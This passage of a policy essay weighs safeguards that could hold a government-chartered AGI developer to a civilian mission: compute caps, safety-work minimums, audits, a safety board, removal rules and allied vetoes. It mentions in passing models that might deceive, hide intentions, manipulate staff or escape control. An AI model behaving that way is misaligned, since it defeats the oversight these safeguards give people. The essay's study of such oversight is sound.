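Military priority would bring such a group closer to controlling armed force. Someone who wants to seize a country normally needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI could do much of their work, the plotters would need fewer people. A civilian project might build equally capable AI, but its models would not already be running weapons and military communications. A leader who took power this way would also have to trust AI with those weapons, which could make it easier for the AI to escape control.

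The armed forces have some protections that companies lack, including laws against unlawful orders and oversight by Congress. Private development can also concentrate power in unelected executives, which is partly why Aschenbrenner wanted a government project. Forethought replies that the rules inside a single project are policies that powerful people can change, whereas a company with competitors has to sell its products or fail.

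Katzke and Futerman argue that AI strong enough to dominate other countries would also let its controllers dominate their own country. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI improved very rapidly, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. Congress would then have chartered an institution with power over billions of people who had never voted for it.

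### Disagreements about facts and values

Barnett and Scher oppose a race run by a single national project, as do the researchers at Forethought, but the two groups disagree about what should replace it. Their largest factual disagreement is over how likely people are to lose control of AI. Barnett and Scher regard this as the default result of building superintelligence soon, so they want a halt and consider lightly regulated companies extremely unsafe too. Forethought's researchers put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 percent, so they would prefer several regulated companies. Expert opinion is also divided. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

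They also disagree, or are unsure, about whether China would speed up in response, whether the government could protect several labs as well as one, and how sudden the jump to superintelligence would be. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney splits the case for deterrence into claims that readers can check separately. Intelligence agencies and security engineers could at least partly answer some of these questions, and a government ought to ask them before it starts a race.

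People can agree on every probability and still disagree about how much risk of dictatorship at home is worth accepting for a better chance of staying ahead of China, because they value national independence, individual freedom and the lives of foreigners differently. Better intelligence would not settle that disagreement. Forethought poses roughly this choice and finds it very hard. Hastings-Woodhouse considers it essential to stop authoritarian states from dominating the world with AI, but wants a national project to be ready to give up on building AGI quickly if it cannot do so safely.

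Elected representatives have a better claim than a company to decide whether military work gets priority, but a vote in Congress cannot make a model safe or stop Beijing from feeling threatened. On the evidence so far, a limited military task with an end date is much easier to defend than a standing rule that military work comes first. That rule would make the developer's deadlines, secrecy and foreign relations more dangerous, and the safety benefits claimed for a government project do not depend on it.

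## Which safeguards could hold a chartered developer to its civilian mission?

A charter could let a developer do limited military tasks without putting military work first. Congress would need to write rules that officials cannot easily evade and that still hold when a president dislikes them. Court decisions in 2025 and 2026 weakened one of the most obvious safeguards, an independent board whose members a president cannot fire.

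### Putting civilian purposes first

Congress could rank the developer's purposes, with science, public welfare and safe development above defense. This would reverse the order in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The ranking would help most when the developer negotiates contracts or senators question its nominees, because managers could cite the law when refusing to put military work first.

However, a broad purpose is easy to reinterpret. The Atomic Energy Commission used "common defense and security" to justify basic physics, and a defense secretary could use "public welfare" to justify missile research. The courts might not help, because a plaintiff usually has to show an injury, and it is hard to identify anyone who is injured when a laboratory switches from protein research to missile research.

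No agency in this history had a charter that put civilian purposes first but still allowed defense work. Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, is a recent test of how much a statutory purpose can protect. Its charter, as Judge Nina Pillard (2026) quoted it in *Abramowitz v. Lake*, calls for "accurate, objective, and comprehensive" news. Before March 2025 it broadcast in 49 languages. By November 2026 it was down to eight, according to a court declaration that Keys (2026) described in *Appeals court blocks Trump administration's firing of VOA director*. The quoted words set a standard for the news but no minimum amount. A charter for an AGI developer would probably hold better if it included numerical requirements.

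### Making Congress approve a change of mission

A developer can be redirected toward military work without any change to its statute, which only Congress can amend. A rule requiring Congress's approval for such a shift therefore needs a measurable trigger. For example, if military work took more than 15 percent of compute for six months, the developer would have to cut it back unless Congress passed a law allowing more. Congress could not leave that decision to a single committee, because the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

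The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required a report and a 90-day wait before any industrial use of atomic energy. Although that rule restricted civilian work, it is a useful model for a new charter, which could require the same steps before a new military program.

This safeguard blocks quiet changes made through budgets and appointments. Officials could evade it by presenting a military project as civilian, or by moving in steps too small to trigger it. French governments did something similar with their plutonium reactors in the 1950s. The safeguard also offers no protection if Congress wants the change, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy usually did.

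### A cap on military work

A cap would limit the share of revenue a developer could earn from national-security customers, or the share of compute it could give them. This would keep the developer from depending on military income. If the charter explicitly overrode the Defense Production Act, the cap would also limit priority-rated orders. In the earlier example, a rated order took 20 of a developer's 100 units of compute. Eight of those 20 were spare, so civilian uses lost 12. A cap of 15 units would reduce that loss to 7.

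A cap on military revenue alone would be easy to evade, because the military might not pay for the developer's work, just as the armed services did not pay for the Atomic Energy Commission's bombs. A cap on compute used for military work would also cover unpaid work.

Even with a cap on military use of the developer's compute, the Pentagon could copy a finished model and run it on other chips. That would do little harm to the civilian mission, since it would use none of the developer's compute. Training is a bigger loophole. One general model serves everybody, so managers could design a training run around a military requirement and record it as civilian. A cap therefore has to come with some control over the research agenda.

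The closest precedent, Truman's 1947 limit on fissionable material for uses other than weapons, again favored the military. It suggests that officials can run a strategic program under a numerical limit, but it doesn't show that the armed forces would accept such a limit on themselves.

### A minimum for safety work

Suppose the law guarantees safety work at least 10 of the developer's 100 units. Safety work had 12 units before the rated order, so managers can take at most 2 from it. They still need 12 units in total, so at least 10 must come from users and training.

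| Rule | Civilian users | Training | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum; managers protect users and training | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Minimum of 10; users and training share the remaining loss | 43.75 | 26.25 | 10 |
| The same, but managers relabel 6 units of military testing | 47.5 | 28.5 | 4, reported as 10 |

The 10-unit minimum has no effect if managers cut everything in proportion, because safety work keeps 10.4 units anyway. If a second order took another 20 units, the minimum would leave safety work with 10 units instead of 7.8, and users and training would lose a combined 19.6.

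The last row shows how managers could evade the rule. Suppose 6 of the military's 20 units go to testing whether a targeting tool works reliably. If managers record these tests as safety work, they need only 4 other units to reach the legal minimum of 10, and they can return the 6 units they save to users and training. Only those 4 units would then go to finding out whether the developer's models might deceive people or escape control. With 10 units of military testing to relabel, managers could end all other safety work and still meet the minimum on paper.

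They would be tempted to do this even if the Pentagon never asked, because it reduces the order's burden on their other customers. Even an honest manager might count checking whether a military version of a model hides its intentions, because that work protects everyone.

Congress could make relabeling harder by excluding from the minimum any test that a customer orders for its own product. This would leave out some real safety work, but the developer could still do that work on top of the minimum. The law should also set the minimum as a percentage, since a fixed 10 units would be only 1 percent of the total for a developer that had grown to 1,000. And it should give safety staff access to the military models, because they could not test those models with chips alone.

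No government has tried such a minimum. The nearest precedent is OpenAI's voluntary 2023 pledge for its Superalignment research program. In 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse described the program as abandoned.

### Accounts that someone can check

A cap or a minimum is hard to enforce unless outsiders know how the developer divides its compute. The charter could require the developer to report each quarter what share goes to civilian users, military users, training and safety work. This would make it harder to use secrecy to pressure the developer, without revealing what the military was doing.

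Auditors could check part of these accounts by technical means. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a method in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Because the method shows only whether a chip is in use, it could help verify how much computing took place, but someone would have to read the job records and question staff to check what the computing was for.

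Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical expertise, like those Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the bank rescue that began in 2008. She notes that the law already requires reports to Congress twice a year on the findings of the Defense Department's inspector general. The department must publish these reports within 60 days, without material that could endanger national security. Compute accounts could follow the same schedule.

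An inspector general's auditors would look for hazards and check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. To detect redirection toward military or intelligence work, they would also need the power to examine how managers categorized each job. Officials could still hide the redirection by classifying the accounts or by using categories as broad as "research". A president could also dismiss the inspector general.

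### Hastings-Woodhouse's board and pauses

In the most detailed design for a government AGI project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a civilian-led expert board that could reject the training of new models and some uses of models inside the project. She drew partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three from one party. Unlike her proposed board, it can only make recommendations to the Energy Department.

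Each new model would have to pass several checkpoints:

- before the main training run
- after that run but before further training
- before staff use the model inside the project
- before the model gets access to new systems, data or computing resources

At each checkpoint, technical staff would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. The model could go forward only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Nuclear regulators work similarly. By one account, designers of a US reactor must show that a large core meltdown is likely to happen less than once in 10,000 years.

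Any member of the technical staff could also stop a training run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it in writing to the audit and risk teams within an hour, and longer pauses would need more senior approval. The board would make the final decision on whether to resume. The president could also order a halt.

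This design was meant to prevent accidents and misuse, and it deals with military priority only indirectly. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted civilian leadership because AGI's benefits and dangers reach far beyond the military, but she would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible and leave strategic uses to others. If the Pentagon wanted a model to plan air strikes, the board could ask whether the model might escape control but could not object that the chips should have gone to cancer research.

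The checkpoints would still weaken some military pressure. The developer would have to make a safety case even if a general set a deadline, and connecting a model to a weapons network would presumably count as new access. But the president could use the power to halt training to stop a civilian run and free its chips for military use.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a separate office to track rivals' progress, so that the people building AGI cannot exaggerate the threat to justify hurrying. She suggests it could be part of the Defense Department, which would make the estimates independent of the developer but not of its military customer.

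She accepts that her rules would delay AGI until researchers can make convincing safety cases for much stronger models. A board that followed those rules would therefore often refuse approval, and a president in a hurry would want to replace the board.

### Can a president fire the board?

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect members of any similar board that wields executive power. The same day, the court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI developer would lack.

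Lawyers could argue that a board approving training runs is different because it would govern only its own project, whereas the powers the court discussed, such as issuing regulations and bringing lawsuits, mostly affect private parties. The argument looks weaker for a developer with military customers. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025), three judges treated brokering peace abroad as executive power, and they would probably view military AI the same way.

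Organizing the developer as a nonprofit corporation would not avoid the problem. The Institute of Peace was a nonprofit corporation, but the judges counted it as part of the government, for much the same reasons the Supreme Court had given for Amtrak. The judges' order only suspended a lower court's ruling during an appeal, so it was not a final decision.

The institute's board offers an even clearer warning. It had 15 members, 12 of them legally protected against removal at will. In March 2025 President Trump fired the appointed members without citing the legal grounds for removal. That left an institute founded to promote peace under three officials who sat on the board because of their government jobs: the secretary of state, the secretary of defense and the president of the National Defense University, which is part of the Defense Department. They replaced the institute's president and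 transferred its headquarters to another agency. A charter for an AGI developer should not reserve board seats for officials from its customers.

The Congressional Research Service lists substitutes for protected terms, including Senate confirmation, supermajority votes and quorums, the minimum number of members needed for any decision. If the quorum were based on all seats, including empty ones, three members could not act for a board of 15. Quorums would work well with Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints, where a model needs the board's approval to go forward. If a president fired most of the board, new training would stop until the Senate confirmed replacements.

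But an empty board would also stop civilian models, while the military kept using the models it already had. A president with little interest in the civilian mission might accept that.

As another safeguard, Congress could let only the board dismiss the developer's head. It used this arrangement at Voice of America. On November 10, 2026, Pillard and two other judges found the rule constitutional and held that officials could not fire the broadcaster's director, Michael Abramowitz, without a majority vote of a separate advisory board. Keys reports that the judges noted the president kept indirect authority because he could remove the board's members.

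Hoyt (2026) reported in *Lake not allowed to fire VOA director and 'ignore' congressional statute* that Trump had already fired six of the board's seven members in 2025. Abramowitz, VOA's director, won his case but was on administrative leave throughout it, as were about 1,300 of his colleagues at first. The law protected his position but not the broadcaster's work. At an AGI developer, requiring board approval to fire the head would mainly delay the firing, because a president would first need to get new board members confirmed.

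### Letting cleared staff object

People working on a secret project are the most likely to know when managers relabel military tests or deprive a civilian project of resources. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting them take a dispute to a panel of three technical experts, ideally from outside their chain of command, and appeal its decision. She based the idea on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for professional disagreements.

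She admits that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using existing dissent channels, and that retaliation sometimes happens even where agencies forbid it. The federal office that handles whistleblower cases says it is "untested" whether the law protects the channels' users. She would therefore write that protection into law.

Her channel is only for safety risks, so an engineer who thought the Pentagon was taking too many chips could not use it. Congress could fix this by letting staff report violations of the cap, the safety minimum or the compute accounts. That might be the best defense against relabeling, because the people running a test know what it is for.

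Officials could still silence a critic by revoking the person's security clearance, as they did with Oppenheimer. A charter could at least bar the military customer from deciding on the clearance of anyone who had complained about its work, and let staff take complaints to cleared members of Congress.

### Sharing control with allies

Shared control makes CERN's ban on military work hard to remove. Belfield thought CERN was a misleading comparison for an AI project because advanced AI has far more military value than particle physics. He preferred the model of the F-35 fighter program, which the United States leads. Allies share the costs and get access in three tiers, based partly on how much they pay.

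Belfield's partnership would include the United States, European allies, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, along with companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI. It would start with one pilot computing cluster and build larger ones if that went well. He ranks this plan above a private or purely national project on five of seven qualities, including safety and peacefulness, but last on feasibility.

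He uses "peaceful" to mean unlikely to cause instability or war, rather than limited to civilian work. He argues that an adversary would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because Washington could hardly persuade so many partners to join one in secret. Like Hastings-Woodhouse, he wanted to prevent accidents and misuse, but he thought more than she did about preventing war. He did not design the partnership to resist military priority, and the fighter program he took as a model gives the American military first access.

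Allies could still make redirection harder. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions and only notify or consult its partners, but they could protest or leave. A threat to leave would give them some leverage because the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking equipment and Taiwan makes the chips. But many of these allies also have armies that want AI, and if the most reluctant partner left, fewer would remain to object.

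A veto would protect the mission better. In a separate proposal on chip controls, Belfield describes hardware that starts a training run only after every party has approved it cryptographically. If the partners adopted this, any one government could block a run it considered too military. The veto would not cover models already trained. Belfield would also put the data centers on American soil under American guard, so the United States could probably seize them in a crisis. Congress might also refuse to give foreign governments so much power.

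### Would a separate military agency start another race?

Congress could assign military AI to a different agency, as it did with most defense work in space when it created NASA. If the Pentagon had its own source of models, it would have less reason to demand a civilian developer's chips or take over its board. But if the developer needed the Pentagon's support for a project, the Pentagon could still get around the separation by setting requirements for that project, as the Air Force did with the Shuttle.

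A serious objection is that the new agency might become a second developer racing the first. Livermore and Los Alamos have competed to design nuclear weapons since 1952. Two government AGI developers would compete for the same chips and researchers, and each could cite the other's progress as a reason to hurry.

Whether the agency joined the race would depend on what it was allowed to train. It could adapt finished models and run them on classified networks, as the Pentagon already does, without joining. Congress could prohibit it from training any model with more than a set amount of compute, or require its largest models to pass the same safety checkpoints as the civilian developer's.

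An agency that cannot train its own leading model must get one from another developer. If the chartered developer is the only source, it again faces pressure to do military work. If several private companies still build comparable models, the agency can buy from them, and Congress does not need to create a new competitor.

Belfield's plan would eventually remove those other suppliers. In its later stages, chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips first to the partnership, and perhaps only to it, until most of the largest training runs took place there. That could slow the race among developers, but it would leave the military with no alternative to the partnership. A legislature probably has to decide whether the race or the military's reliance on a single supplier worries it more.

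### What if an emergency overrides the charter?

In a major war, a president would probably override many of these rules, and Congress would probably help. The charter should therefore include an exception for major wars. Without one, officials who urgently needed chips would stretch the charter's definitions, and the stretched definitions could outlast the war.

An emergency clause could require the president to state how much compute the military needs and for how long. The military's access could expire after 60 days unless Congress voted to extend it, and the developer could publish the amount of compute even if the work stayed secret. A general declaration of national emergency should not be enough to trigger the clause, because such declarations are so common.

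The clause could suspend the cap on military work but keep the minimum for safety. In the 100-unit example, the armed forces could still take up to 90 units. The 10 units reserved for safety would be especially useful in a war, when the military would be rushing new systems into use.

An expiry date can become a formality. Congress has repeatedly renewed the Defense Production Act since 1950, and presidents approved the Atomic Energy Commission's bomb production every year, long after the emergency of 1947 had eased. But those presidents decided in secret and did not need a vote. Under a 60-day clause, members of Congress would have to vote publicly to keep hospitals and researchers waiting.
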